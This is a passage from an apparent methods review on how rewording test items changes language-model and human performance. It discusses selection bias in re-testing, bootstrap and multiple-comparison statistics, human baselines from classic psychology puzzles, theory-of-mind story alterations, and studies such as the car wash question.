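Researchers sometimes test altered items only if the model solved the originals, because a model that failed an original can't do worse on the altered version. In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) did this with AI agents that analyse computer programs to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag. They renamed the challenges or paraphrased their descriptions, and gave each model only the challenges it had solved the first time, so the score on the originals is 100% by construction.

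This guarantees a drop whenever a model is inconsistent. An item that a model solves 80% of the time has an 80% chance of getting into the test, and then a 20% chance of failing on the next attempt. If the researchers change nothing at all, a set of such items will show a 20-point "drop". For a mixture of items,

expected drop = noise floor / (2 × accuracy),

where the noise floor is the share of all items whose result differs between two identical runs. The table uses this formula to work out how much noise would produce the drops on the harder set of challenges, NYU-CTF.

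| Model | Solved at first attempt | Drop after renaming | Noise floor that would produce it | Drop after paraphrasing | Noise floor that would produce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 48% | 7.7 points | 7% | 7.7 points | 7% |
| Codex | 28% | 18.8 points | 10% | 12.5 points | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 30.0 points | 23% | 25.0 points | 20% |

Nobody has measured these agents' noise floor on these challenges. In the clinical experiment, the six models' noise floors ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Noise in that range could plausibly explain the drops for Opus 4.7 and Codex, but it could explain GPT-5's drop only if GPT-5 was very inconsistent. The sample is also small, so Codex's 18.8-point drop amounts to three challenges out of 16.

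No model lost more than 5 points on picoCTF, an easier set, even though there was more evidence of memorisation there. Given only the descriptions, Opus 4.7 reproduced 7.4% of picoCTF's flags exactly, while no model reproduced any from NYU-CTF. Noise would explain why the drops were larger on the less memorised set, since models solved most picoCTF challenges reliably and had more trouble with the others. Benkraouda and colleagues acknowledge that they made only one attempt per challenge. Their conclusion that most solutions survive the changes still holds, because noise can only have made the drops look bigger.

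This applies to *XYEval* (2026) as well as *Reveree*. *XYEval* gives agents misleading advice and reports relative drops of 18% to 27% on a very hard benchmark, counting only tasks that each model solved without the advice. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) found that questions with high initial accuracy mostly got worse on the next measurement, while those with low initial accuracy mostly improved. This is partly because accuracy near 100% has little room to rise.

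The opposite mistake would inflate a wording gap. If a team rewrites only the trivialised items that a model failed, an item that the model solves 30% of the time will show a 30-point "recovery" even if the wording stays the same. The scores on the 64 puzzles avoid this error because every model attempted all of them in both versions. A team that wants to study only failures should rerun the unchanged items alongside the rewrites and compare the two new scores.

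### Repeated runs, groups of items and many models

Running every version ten times gives a much better estimate of each item's success rate, but it doesn't add items. Bellibatlu and colleagues first tried four cases and got a noise floor of 13.6%, compared with 8.7% with 16 cases. So a team should combine the ten results into one success rate per item and version, and count 64 items rather than 640 answers.

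McNemar's test needs a plain success or failure, so with success rates it's easier to use the bootstrap, as the re-analysis of the school problems did with its templates. Each draw picks 64 items at random, with repeats allowed, and averages the differences between their two success rates. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the averages gives a confidence interval for the wording gap. If the interval includes zero, chance remains a reasonable explanation.

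If several items come from the same template or original puzzle, the resampling should draw each template or puzzle with all its versions, for the same reason that the school problems needed mixed-effects models. Grouping can change the conclusion considerably. In *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), the top tier of models on SWE-bench Verified contained 13 models when the resampling drew tasks individually, but only four when it drew whole code repositories.

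Testing more models makes it more likely that at least one will show a significant gap by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so for nine models it falls from 0.05 to about 0.0056. On the 64 puzzles, only two models could meet that threshold: GPT-4o if it lost no more than two items, and Gemini 2.0 Flash if it lost no more than one. The largest of several gaps is also likely to be an overestimate, because it may be the largest partly by chance.

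When there are hundreds of tests, researchers often limit the expected share of false findings instead, which is less strict. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, tested whether a short cue could sway models' moral choices. On BBQ, a benchmark about social bias, 39% of the initially neutral cases responded more strongly to a cue in one direction than in the other, and 29% did after this correction. On average, though, the cues moved choices by 12 to 18 points, far more than the 1.1 to 2.5 points from re-running the unchanged questions.

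All nine models improved on the rewritten puzzles, but they all took the same 64 pairs, so a few unusually easy rewrites could have helped every model. If the models were independent and each was equally likely to go up or down, the chance of all nine moving the same way would be 1 in 256. A better test averages the nine models' differences for each puzzle and bootstraps over the puzzles. This is a single test, so it needs no correction for multiple models, but it requires every model's result on every item.

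## Do people show the same gap?

Long before language models existed, psychologists reworded problems that people had failed and found that people's success also depends on wording. So we need to know how people do on the same items to interpret a model's wording gap properly.

### Birds and worms

In 1983 the psychologist Tom Hudson showed young children pictures of birds and a smaller number of worms. Many couldn't say how many more birds than worms there were, but they could usually say how many birds wouldn't get a worm.

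Both questions have the same answer, so the children could evidently compare two groups and probably failed because of the phrase "how many more than". But the new question also hints at a method, which is to match each bird with a worm and count the birds left over, much like the pairing off in the football-fan problem. The scores don't show whether the children did better because the difficult phrase was gone, because they had a hint, or both.

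Gelman (1978), in *Cognitive Development*, had already criticised giving children of all ages the same standard task and concluding that those who failed it lacked the ability. New and modified tasks were beginning to show what preschoolers could do.

### Letters on cards, drinkers in a bar

The best-known example in adults is a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To check the rule, you need to turn over D and 7. A D with anything but a 3 behind it breaks the rule, and so does a 7 with a D behind it. The 3 can't break the rule, yet people choose it much more often than the 7. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, cite a study in which even mathematics students and academic mathematicians got less than 50% right.

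In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox asked people to imagine they were police officers looking for underage drinkers. The rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over 21. If the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16, most people see at once that they should check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink. According to the magazine Nautilus, 75% solved this version.

In the letters-and-numbers version, the solver has to find out whether a rule is true. In the bar version, the rule is in force and the solver looks for someone breaking it, which draws attention to the 16-year-old. Some of the improvement may come from this difference in the task.

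Familiar stories don't help everyone either. In 1972 British participants did better with a rule about the postage on sealed and unsealed envelopes, but Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics* reports that Griggs and Cox couldn't reproduce this with Americans, or an earlier improvement with a rule about travel. Britain charged less for unsealed letters at the time, so British participants may already have known the rule. A human score on a reworded problem so depends on who takes the test.

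### One puzzle with disks and with monsters

In the Tower of Hanoi, three disks of different sizes sit on three pegs. The solver moves one disk at a time, takes only the top disk from a peg, and never puts a disk on a smaller one. Psychologists have given the same puzzle other stories, including two about monsters holding globes. In the "move" version, the monsters pass globes to one another. In the "change" version, each monster keeps its globe but changes its size.

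| | Tower of Hanoi | Monsters move globes | Monsters change globes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the solver moves | A disk | A globe | A monster, by changing the size of its globe |
| The three places | Pegs | Monsters | Globe sizes |
| What blocks a move | A smaller disk in the same place | A larger globe in the same place | A larger monster in the same place |

These puzzles are isomorphs, meaning every position and every legal move in one corresponds to exactly one in the others. Each has 27 positions because each of three things can be in any of three places.

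According to *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty* (Kotovsky and Kushmerick, 1991), people in 1970s experiments took about twice as long to solve the change version as the move version. It also reports that when Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon tried more versions in 1985, the hardest took up to 16 times as long as the easiest, the original puzzle with disks. That ratio compares the two extremes and measures time, not failure. But even the twofold difference can't come from the logic, which is the same in both versions.

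Kotovsky and Kushmerick attribute the gap to memory. In the move version, a solver often has to compare globes held by two different monsters, and so has to keep one in mind. In the change version, the solver has to imagine the globe's new size before comparing it with another. While people were still learning the rules, they had no capacity left to plan even two moves ahead, and after many slow moves they were no closer to the goal than at the start. Once they knew the rules, they finished in about a minute with either version.

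*Thinking With a Mouse* supports this explanation. In its experiment, people who could manipulate the puzzle directly on a screen solved the change version in half the time that people needed with pencil and paper. The screen presumably reduced how much they had to remember. A model's written steps may help in a similar way, so a rewrite that needs more bookkeeping could be harder for a model that has to answer immediately than for one that can think first.

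### Linda in whole numbers

The Linda problem, one of the original puzzles behind the unpuzzles, also has a reworded version. It asks how many of 100 people who fit Linda's description are bank tellers, and how many are feminist bank tellers. With this wording, far fewer people give a higher number for feminist bank tellers than for bank tellers.

Psychologists disagree about what this shows. Gerd Gigerenzer and others argue that people reason well about counts, and that "likely" has several everyday meanings, so the usual answer to the original question needn't be an error. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who devised the problem, thought that counting makes it obvious that one group is part of the other, but that people who miss this without that cue have still made a mistake.

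The disagreement is the same as the one about whether a model's reasoning must survive a change of wording, and people's scores don't settle it either. Other famous errors also depend on the setting. Psychologists used Hans K. and the engineers to test base-rate neglect, the tendency to ignore background frequencies, but Lampinen and colleagues note that several studies have found the opposite tendency.

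### What a human baseline adds

Two versions of a problem can have identical logic and still differ greatly in difficulty. If models do better on a rewrite, the rewrite may simply be easier, and one way to find out is to give both versions to people. The useful figure is then

excess gap = model's wording gap − people's wording gap on the same items.

o1 scored 50% on the trivialised items and 59% on the rewrites. If people's scores rose from 80% to 89%, the excess gap would be zero, and clearer rewrites could explain o1's whole improvement. If people scored 90% on both, o1's 9-point gain would need an explanation specific to the model.

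The subtraction is only a rough guide. People who solve 98% of the trivialised items can't improve by 9 points, however clear the rewrites are. The familiar wording may also mislead people who know the original puzzles, so a team should ask participants which puzzles they recognise and report scores for those who recognise them separately. A change that doesn't hinder people could still hinder a model. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank in a number grid, GPT-4's score fell while people's rose.

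### When beliefs get in the way of logic

Lampinen and colleagues compared models with people directly, on newly written problems that neither could have seen before. One kind was the syllogism, an argument with two premises and a conclusion. Consider these two:

- Every student reads, and some readers write essays, so some students write essays.
- Every student reads, and some readers are professors, so some students are professors.

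Both arguments are invalid because the readers in the second premise might not be students. People often accept the first, whose conclusion is believable, but are much less likely to accept the second. In an earlier study, participants accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions 90% of the time.

In the new experiment, people and all the models did better on syllogisms when the logic agreed with their beliefs. On a simpler task, completing sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...", neither people nor models showed a detectable effect. On Wason's puzzle, people and three of the five models did significantly better with realistic rules. The other two models also did better, but not significantly.

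People did badly on that last puzzle. They had to choose exactly two of the four cards, so a guesser had a one-in-six chance, and as a group they did not score significantly above that. Those who took longer did better, mostly on the realistic rules. Models generally scored higher than people and showed larger effects of content.

All these models, including GPT-3.5, are several generations old. The experiment still shows that a model can have a gap between two wordings without having memorised either, and that people can show a similar gap. Similar scores may have different causes, though, because people's beliefs come partly from experience of the world, while a model's expectations come from text.

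### Students and models read the same code

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, tested 50 computer science undergraduates on short programs. Obfuscation makes code harder to read without changing what it does, usually to protect it from copying. The team took ten programs in Python and ten in JavaScript and made four obfuscated versions of each:

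- One replaced the names in the code with meaningless ones.
- One used misleading names. In a function that computes a number sequence, for example, the input *n* became "_lastNSecs".
- One rearranged the order of execution, so that a reader has to follow detours to see what happens next.
- One combined meaningless names with the rearrangement.

Each student had 75 minutes to work out what 12 programs would output, using only pencil and paper, and never saw two versions of the same program. That produced 600 answers.

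*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) then tested seven small open-weight models on the same 100 versions. The table shows the percentage correct for the students and for the two models that did well enough to compare. Both models can write out reasoning before answering, and both are far weaker than today's leading models.

| Version of the program | Students | DeepSeek-R1 (7B version) | SmolLM3-3B |
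|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.5 | 63.8 | 45.0 |
| Meaningless names | 38.7 | 64.2 | 44.0 |
| Misleading names | 38.0 | 51.8 | 34.2 |
| Rearranged execution | 34.2 | 57.0 | 37.6 |
| Meaningless names and rearranged execution | 31.1 | 56.2 | 33.0 |

Rearranging the code lowered the students' scores by 6 points and each model's by 7. The similar drops suggest that the rearranged code is simply harder to follow. Without the students' scores, we might have blamed the models' losses on a dependence on familiar-looking code. Misleading names lowered the students' scores by only 2 points but the models' by 11 or 12, an excess gap of about 9 points, so the names seem to have misled the models more than the students.

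This evidence is suggestive at best, because there were only about 120 human answers per version. Chance could move the students' 2-point loss by about 12 points in either direction, a range that includes the models' losses. Even the students' overall fall from 40.5% to 31.1% could be due to chance if we treat the answers as independent.

The students' results also differed by language. In JavaScript, accuracy fell from 43.3% on the original programs to 15.9% on the most heavily obfuscated ones, a drop too large to be due to chance. In Python, it rose from 37.5% to 52.5% when the names were meaningless. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that students made hasty assumptions based on the original Python names and traced the code more carefully without them, but a rise of that size could also be due to chance.

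Le and colleagues emphasise that experienced programmers improved with misleading names, from 40.5% to 55.6%, and that no model reproduced this pattern. Only one model gained at all, from 9.4% to 13.4%. But the programmers' percentages fit 17 correct answers out of 42 and 15 out of 27, and with so few answers, a difference that size could easily arise by chance.

Le and colleagues also looked at whether models and students found the same versions hard. For the four thinking models, the correlation with the students' accuracy was between 0.30 and 0.47, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. For the other three it was between 0.02 and 0.10. Phi-4 Mini had the highest correlation, but it got at most 6% of any kind of version right, so that figure is based on only a few correct answers. The pattern still suggests that thinking models share more of people's difficulties than the other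 models do, which would make a human baseline more informative for them.

### Puzzles in disguised languages

A trial with language puzzles shows how much a human baseline can change the interpretation of a gap. *LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each problem gives words or phrases in an unfamiliar language with their translations, and the solver has to infer the rules and translate new examples. Models may already know something about the languages, so the team disguised the languages by swapping letters.

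The swaps had to preserve the patterns a solver needs. In Turkish, for example, the ending that means "without" is -siz after *e* or *i* and -suz after *o* or *u*. A swap that split these vowel pairs could make the problem unsolvable. Two medallists from the international competition checked a sample of the disguised problems and confirmed that the same steps still solved them.

The best models scored about 59% on the original problems and at most 48% on the disguised ones. Scores dropped similarly on five problems that weren't yet online, so memorised solutions can't fully explain the drop. Khouja and colleagues attribute it mainly to models' knowledge of the languages, which doesn't help once the letters change.

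To find out whether the disguise itself adds difficulty, they recruited 172 English speakers with university degrees who spoke no other language. Each person had up to 45 minutes for one of six easy problems, and half got a disguised version. People averaged 21.7% on the originals and 16.0% on the disguised problems, a drop of 5.7 points. On the same six problems, the models dropped by 12.8 points, from 27.8% to 15.0%, which is about 7 points more than people did.

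That figure is very uncertain. After allowing for differences between the problems, the team estimated people's drop at 5.8 points (p = 0.059), with a 95% confidence interval from a drop of about 12 points to no drop. The excess gap could therefore be anywhere from about 1 to 13 points, even if we treat the models' scores as exact. The team also reports two different figures for the models' drop on these problems. The one in the main text is 8.6 points, which would reduce the excess to about 3. There, the team also describes the drop for thinking models as on a par with people's.

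The results for individual problems are more informative. The table shows how many points each group gained or lost when the language was disguised.

| Language | People | Models | Score from random guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kabyle | −15.7 | −4.4 | 5.0 |
| Amele | −11.7 | −4.5 | 0.0 |
| Tariana | −7.1 | −10.0 | 0.0 |
| Umbrian | −7.1 | −11.3 | 0.0 |
| Ligurian | +1.9 | −27.8 | 28.6 |
| Warlpiri | +4.8 | −19.0 | 20.8 |

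When the problems are ranked by how much scores dropped, the order for people is almost exactly the reverse of the order for models. People's scores dropped most on the problems where models' scores dropped least, and the models' two largest drops came on problems where people's scores did not drop at all. If the disguise made some problems harder for any solver, people and models should have had their largest drops on the same problems. The human figures are noisy, with about 14 people per version of each problem, and guessing explains part of the pattern. On the Ligurian problem, people scored no better than random guessers even on the original, so their scores had no room to fall.

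Only half of the participants did better than chance, so guessing is a problem for the whole trial. People also tended to spend less time on the disguised problems (p = 0.071), and Khouja and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar spelling made them try less hard. If so, part of people's drop comes from discouragement, and subtracting their whole drop from the models' drop would make the models look better than they should. The trial would have been more informative with participants who could solve most of the original problems.

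A human baseline also can't reveal difficulties that only models have. Models read text in chunks of letters, and a disguised word may break into unusual chunks. Khouja and colleagues tested whether this lowers scores by making one model read the text letter by letter, and its scores didn't improve. But that model got only 8.7% of the originals right in the normal format, too few to show much either way.

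### Do people recite old solutions?

These experiments show that people's accuracy depends on wording. Recitation is more specific, and its closest human parallel is a habit that psychologists call mental set. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water. In one, the task was to measure 100 units using jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 units. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour out enough to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice.

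Luchins gave people several puzzles with this same solution, followed by one with jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20. The old method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but so does filling the first jar and pouring out 3. Most people used the long method. In another puzzle, the jars hold 28, 76 and 3, and the target is 25. The old method gives 42, but 28 − 3 works. Many people who had practised the long method failed to find this, although it is easy for people who haven't.

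That last puzzle is very like a trivialised item, because it resembles the earlier puzzles and has an obvious answer that people miss when they have learned another method. But someone who tries the old method gets 42 and can see that this is wrong, so people usually get stuck. Models in the unpuzzles experiment instead gave the old answer confidently, sometimes with a story to make it fit, such as the duck nicknamed "Chicken". People have less to recite than models do, because few have memorised a full written solution to the chameleon puzzle.

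People sometimes fall back on something familiar, as the students did with a program that computes a sequence in which each number is the sum of the previous three. The 14th value is 927, but only one of the 12 students who saw the original or misleading names got it right. Most of the others gave a number close to the input of 14 or a small Fibonacci number, such as 3 or 5. Nguyen and colleagues interpret these answers as guesses by students who never traced the code.

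Luchins's design would suit the unpuzzles. One group of people could study the original chameleon puzzle and its solution, while another group studied something unrelated. Both groups would then solve the trivialised chameleon puzzle and its football version. If only the first group did worse on the chameleon puzzle than on the football version, familiarity with the original would be causing the errors in people too. If both groups did worse on the chameleon puzzle, the football version would be easier.

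## How can one find out what in the wording causes the failure?

Rewriting a problem about chameleons to be about football fans changes its names, numbers, length, sentence structure and resemblance to a famous text. If a model then succeeds, any one or combination of these changes could be responsible. To find out which ones matter, researchers change fewer things at a time.

### One sentence at a time

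The clearest example comes from research on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. In a classic test for children, a person reads the misleading label on a container they can't see into, and the child has to say what that person thinks is inside. Psychologist Michal Kosinski adapted the test for language models. In one story, Anna finds a container of ice cream labelled "jam", reads the label and is delighted. The model should infer that she loves jam, because she has only the label to go by. GPT-4 solved 90% of these stories.

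In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) made small changes that reverse the correct answer. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still gave a probability of 95% to Sam believing that it was full of chocolate. It made the same mistake when Sam couldn't read, and when Sam had filled the bag and written the label herself. When the question was what Sam loves eating, GPT-3.5 leaned towards popcorn (58%), but an accidental double space in the prompt tipped it to chocolate (53%).

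GPT-3.5 may have failed because it was reciting the answer to the standard test, or because it lacked one of the small inferences that the altered story requires: that people can see into a transparent container, that someone reading the label will also look at the container, and that someone who looks will recognise the contents. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) wrote these inferences into the story one at a time. They used 14 stories and collected 20 answers to each wording of each story. Every question had two options, so guessing would score 50%.

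| Wording of the transparent-container story | GPT-3.5 (% correct) | GPT-4 (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| The container is "transparent" | 22 | 20 |
| "See-through" replaces "transparent" | 19 | 20 |
| Adds that anyone can see inside | 19 | 20 |
| Adds that she looks at the container after reading the label | 37 | 40 |
| Adds that she looks carefully at the container before reading the label | 33 | 36 |
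| Adds that she looks and recognizes what is inside | 54 | 90 |
| Control: she looks and recognizes what the label says | Not tested | 27 |
| Control: she looks and visualizes what is inside | Not tested | 56 |

Spelling out what "transparent" means made no difference. Mentioning that Anna looks at the container helped somewhat, and adding that she recognises the contents raised GPT-4's score to 90%. Pi and colleagues conclude that the models mainly failed to infer that a person who looks at a transparent container knows what it holds.

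The two controls rule out simpler explanations. The successful sentence makes the story longer, puts more text between the label and the question, and mentions Anna's mental state. The label-recognition control does all three but scored only 27%. It also makes the story differ from the standard test about as much, so that difference can't explain the recovery. The visualising control is weaker evidence because it also draws attention to the contents.

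The successful sentence nearly gives away the answer, because once the story states that Anna recognises the ice cream, little remains to infer about her beliefs. The experiment therefore identifies the missing step, but it doesn't show that the rest of the ability is sound or explain why the step is missing. GPT-4 scored 13 points lower when Anna recognised the label than when she only looked at the container, which suggests that the label pulls the model towards the wrong answer. A story with a transparent container and no label would show whether GPT-4 makes the inference when no label suggests a different answer.

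### Newer models on similar stories

Published test stories can end up in training data, so *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) uses new ones modelled on Ullman's. In one, Jake finds a see-through box that is labelled as shoes but contains toys. Claude, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, all with thinking on, got full marks on both questions about this story. Grok 3 mini got full marks on one and half marks on the other, and Claude with thinking off got half marks on both.

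Nearly every model also failed two other stories. In one, Adu puts a flower in a transparent bag, and in the other he puts it on top of a chest. He leaves, Lin moves the flower to another visible place, and Adu comes back. The models answered that Adu would look for the flower where he had left it, although he could see it as soon as he looked around. In its reasoning, Claude classified the chest story as a "classic false belief task", which looks like recitation.

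The failure is partly due to how the stories are written. Adu enters the room without knowing what happened there, but the text never mentions him looking around, so a reader could take the question to be about the moment he walks in. In Ullman's version of the second story, the character does look around the room, and GPT-3.5 still failed. De Haan and colleagues suggest that models have trouble picturing the scene. Adding a sentence in which Adu looks around would test both explanations, as it did for Anna. Because there is only one story of each type, the result may also depend on details of that story.

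*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), which Ullman later wrote with Hu and Sosa, argues that alterations like these can add extra demands and test general reasoning instead of theory of mind.

Researchers can also look inside a model, as Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) did in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*. Studying mainly Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, they found a group of attention heads, which carry information between words, that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. The same pattern appeared with out-of-date photographs, where nobody holds a belief, and in tasks that use no natural language. These comparisons apply the logic of a context shift to the model's internal workings, and they suggest that the model can draw on more than a memorised story. They don't show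 that the model always uses this mechanism, and Sahin and colleagues leave open whether other parts deal specifically with beliefs.

### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026 a Mastodon user told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), all four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

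Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tested which part of the question misleads models. They measured how strongly six open-weight models favoured "walk" over "drive", then altered one part of the question at a time by masking it, replacing it with something neutral or contradicting it. Changing the distance moved the models' preference 9 to 38 times as much as changing the goal of washing the car.

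Li and colleagues also varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Someone who wants to wash a car should drive at any distance, while someone going to a coffee shop should drive only if it is far. All six models treated the two errands much alike. For the car wash, they switched from advising walking to advising driving somewhere between 800 metres and 3 kilometres. They seem to have followed a rule about distance. This is a different failure from reciting a particular text, since the question was new and they had no remembered answer to it. These models have at most 32 billion parameters, and Li and colleagues did not run this analysis on the leading models.

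### A hint that helps, and a cautious default

To see how general the problem is, Li and colleagues wrote a benchmark of 500 questions in which an obvious cue conflicts with an unstated constraint. One asks whether it is quicker to carry a 500-pound gun safe upstairs alone or to hire movers. Each of fourteen models answered every question ten times, and a question counted as solved only if all ten answers were right. No model solved more than 75% of the questions.

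Some questions contained a small hint, such as emphasis on "my car" in the car wash question. The models averaged 59.2% on questions without a hint and 74.5% on questions with one. Li and colleagues conclude that models have the necessary knowledge but often don't apply it unprompted.

The size of that gain is doubtful. The published percentages are consistent with 348 questions without a hint and only 37 with one, so most of the questions without a hint have no hinted version. The models averaged 69% on the benchmark's base questions, which also leave the constraint unstated, and scored only about 5 points higher on the hinted questions. A hint can also add information, as in the question about the safe, which specifies that the person is working alone.

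The benchmark's minimal pairs, which are questions that differ only in the feature under test, here the constraint, are more revealing. For example, the person goes to the car wash to pick up a gift card instead of washing the car, or carries a desk lamp upstairs instead of a safe. The easy option is now fine, so a model that understood the constraint should do at least as well. Yet 12 of the 14 models did worse, and the average fell from 69% to 51%. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 81.7% to 46.8%.

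Some of the correct answers to the first question in each pair therefore came from a habit of recommending the more cautious option. A model that always recommends driving gets the car wash question right without any reasoning about the car. Only two models improved, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B, which Li and colleagues consider consistent with genuine reasoning. But a model that tends to recommend the easy option would also improve, and both had solved fewer than half of the questions in which that option was wrong.

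The scoring probably exaggerates the 18-point drop. People could reasonably walk or drive to collect a gift card, and the answer key for the desk lamp accepts either option. If the key for another question accepts only one, a model that picks it 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of picking it ten times in a row. Marking both options correct wherever a sensible person could choose either would measure the caution more fairly.

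The same check would work for the unpuzzles. A model that solves the trivialised river crossing, in which the boat holds everyone, may have noticed the boat's capacity or may just favour short answers. Asking about a boat that is slightly too small would distinguish these two explanations.

### Common text, sentence structure and surrounding text

A model can do better with one wording than another simply because that wording is more ordinary. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues argued that training to predict text makes models better at tasks whose correct answer is probable text, even if the task is mechanical, such as decoding a message in which every letter has moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 decoded 51% of such messages when the answer was a likely sentence and 13%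 when it was an unlikely string of words.

Training a model to reason reduced this effect but did not remove it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested an early version of o1 on the same cipher. Its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

The same team also compared common tasks with rare ones, such as sorting words alphabetically and in reverse. At first o1 did about equally well on both, but the tasks may have been too easy to reveal a difference. When every word in the list began with the letter *i*, o1 was better at alphabetical sorting than at reverse sorting. The amount of thinking can also reveal a difference when accuracy is nearly the same. o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but it wrote far more thinking text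 for the second task.

A rewritten problem could raise a model's score because its answer or method is more common, whether or not the model has memorised the original. A researcher can use an open model that outputs probabilities to compare how likely the two texts and their answers are. Recording how much reasoning each model does also helps, especially when it solves nearly everything in both wordings.

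Sentence structure may also cause failures. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *Syntactic Blind Spots*, took school mathematics problems that five small open-weight models had got wrong. For each problem, they found one with a similar grammatical structure that the model had solved, and had a language model rewrite the failed problem to match it. In one problem, a dragon breathes fire to a distance of 1,000 feet, and a heroine can throw a javelin 400 feet, or three times as far with a magic gem. How far beyond the flames can she stand and still hit the dragon? A model answered 1,200 feet to the original wording and 200 feet, the correct answer, to a simpler one.

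After the rewrites, each model solved between 13% and 32% of the GSM8K problems it had previously failed. Williamson and colleagues attribute such failures to unfamiliar syntax, but they retested only the failed problems and didn't rerun the original wording alongside the rewrites, so some of the improvement may be due to chance.

Their other evidence is that models tended to fail problems with higher syntactic complexity, most clearly on GSM8K. Their score for a problem is

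complexity = (total integration cost / number of content words) + (peak storage cost / length) + number of content words,

where content words are nouns, names, numbers and verbs. Integration cost counts the content words that separate a word from the one it depends on, and storage cost counts the grammatical expectations a reader has to keep open. The last term isn't adjusted for length, and it dominates. For "Melissa brushes 12 horses on Monday", it contributes 5 and the first term only 0.2. A longer problem therefore gets a higher score even if its sentences are simple, and longer problems often need more steps. To isolate syntax, researchers would have to reorder or split sentences while keeping the same words and facts.

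The text around a problem can also matter. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, placed a long extract from Shakespeare's plays before mathematics and science problems. In other tests, they put an unrelated problem earlier in the conversation or in the same message. Models often reasoned much less about the same problem. The largest drop was 74%, in Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which lost only about 1 point of accuracy on science questions. On the same questions, gpt-oss-120b reasoned 66% less after the Shakespeare extract, and its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6%.

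In a further experiment, the team removed the last 64 tokens from a Qwen model's nearly finished reasoning and let the model continue with different amounts of extra text in front of the problem. The model stopped thinking within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases without extra text and in 46% with 16,000 extra tokens. With extra text, it also used fewer words that often introduce a second look, such as "wait" and "but". The reasoning up to the cut was identical, so the extra text must have made the model more likely to stop checking.

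In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car wash question correctly in all 100 trials when the only instruction was to follow a particular reasoning structure. When the same instruction was placed inside two longer prompts written for real software, the model answered correctly in 0 of 20 trials with one and 6 of 20 with the other. The longer prompts also contained other instructions, so length may not have been the cause.

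In a context-shifted control, everything outside the puzzle should stay the same. The versions of the puzzle also need to be the same length, although nobody has shown that a longer story shortens a model's thinking the way unrelated text does.

### What one change cannot separate

With so many candidate causes, a single rewrite can't identify the right one. Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues (2026), in *One Perturbation Is Not Enough*, prove a result of this kind for models that estimate a physical quantity. Suppose a model's answer depends on several positive numbers, and a test multiplies each by some factor. If the factor by which the answer changes is always the same regardless of the starting numbers, then it must follow the formula

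log *r* = θ₁ log *a*₁ + θ₂ log *a*₂ + … + θₙ log *a*ₙ.

Here *r* is the factor by which the answer changes, *a*₁ is the factor applied to the first number, and θ₁ is how strongly the answer depends on that number. If θ₁ is 0, that number has no effect on the answer. Each test gives one equation with *n* unknowns, so finding all the unknowns takes at least *n* independent tests. A larger change of the same type only gives a multiple of an equation the researcher already has.

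In the team's example, a model watches a video of a droplet falling past a ruler and has to work out the droplet's speed from the distance it moves on the screen, the ruler's scale and the frame rate. Suppose a researcher relabels the ruler so that every distance doubles, and the model's answer stays the same. The model may have tracked the droplet and ignored the ruler, or it may have ignored the whole video. Enlarging the picture, with droplet and ruler together, distinguishes the two cases. A model that tracks the droplet but ignores the ruler will now report a higher speed, while one that ignores the video will give the same answer.

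This proof doesn't cover reworded puzzles, because it needs numerical inputs and answers that follow the formula. No number describes how much a text resembles a famous one, and a yes/no answer about chameleons doesn't follow the formula. Even in the team's own experiment, the one model that took all three tests, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, didn't fit it. Still, if five features each add something to a score, a rewrite that changes all five shows only their sum. If the features interact, for instance because long sentences matter only in famous puzzles, changing each one separately won't be enough either.

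The paper's second theorem carries over better, because it doesn't depend on the formula. It gives the highest expected score for a model that ignores the feature a test changes. Suppose half the chameleon puzzles in a test have 13 purple animals, which makes the answer no, and half have 15, which makes it yes. A model that ignores this number will on average get at most half of them right. In general, the limit is the most common version's share of the test, provided that each version has a different answer and nothing else in the text reveals which version it is.

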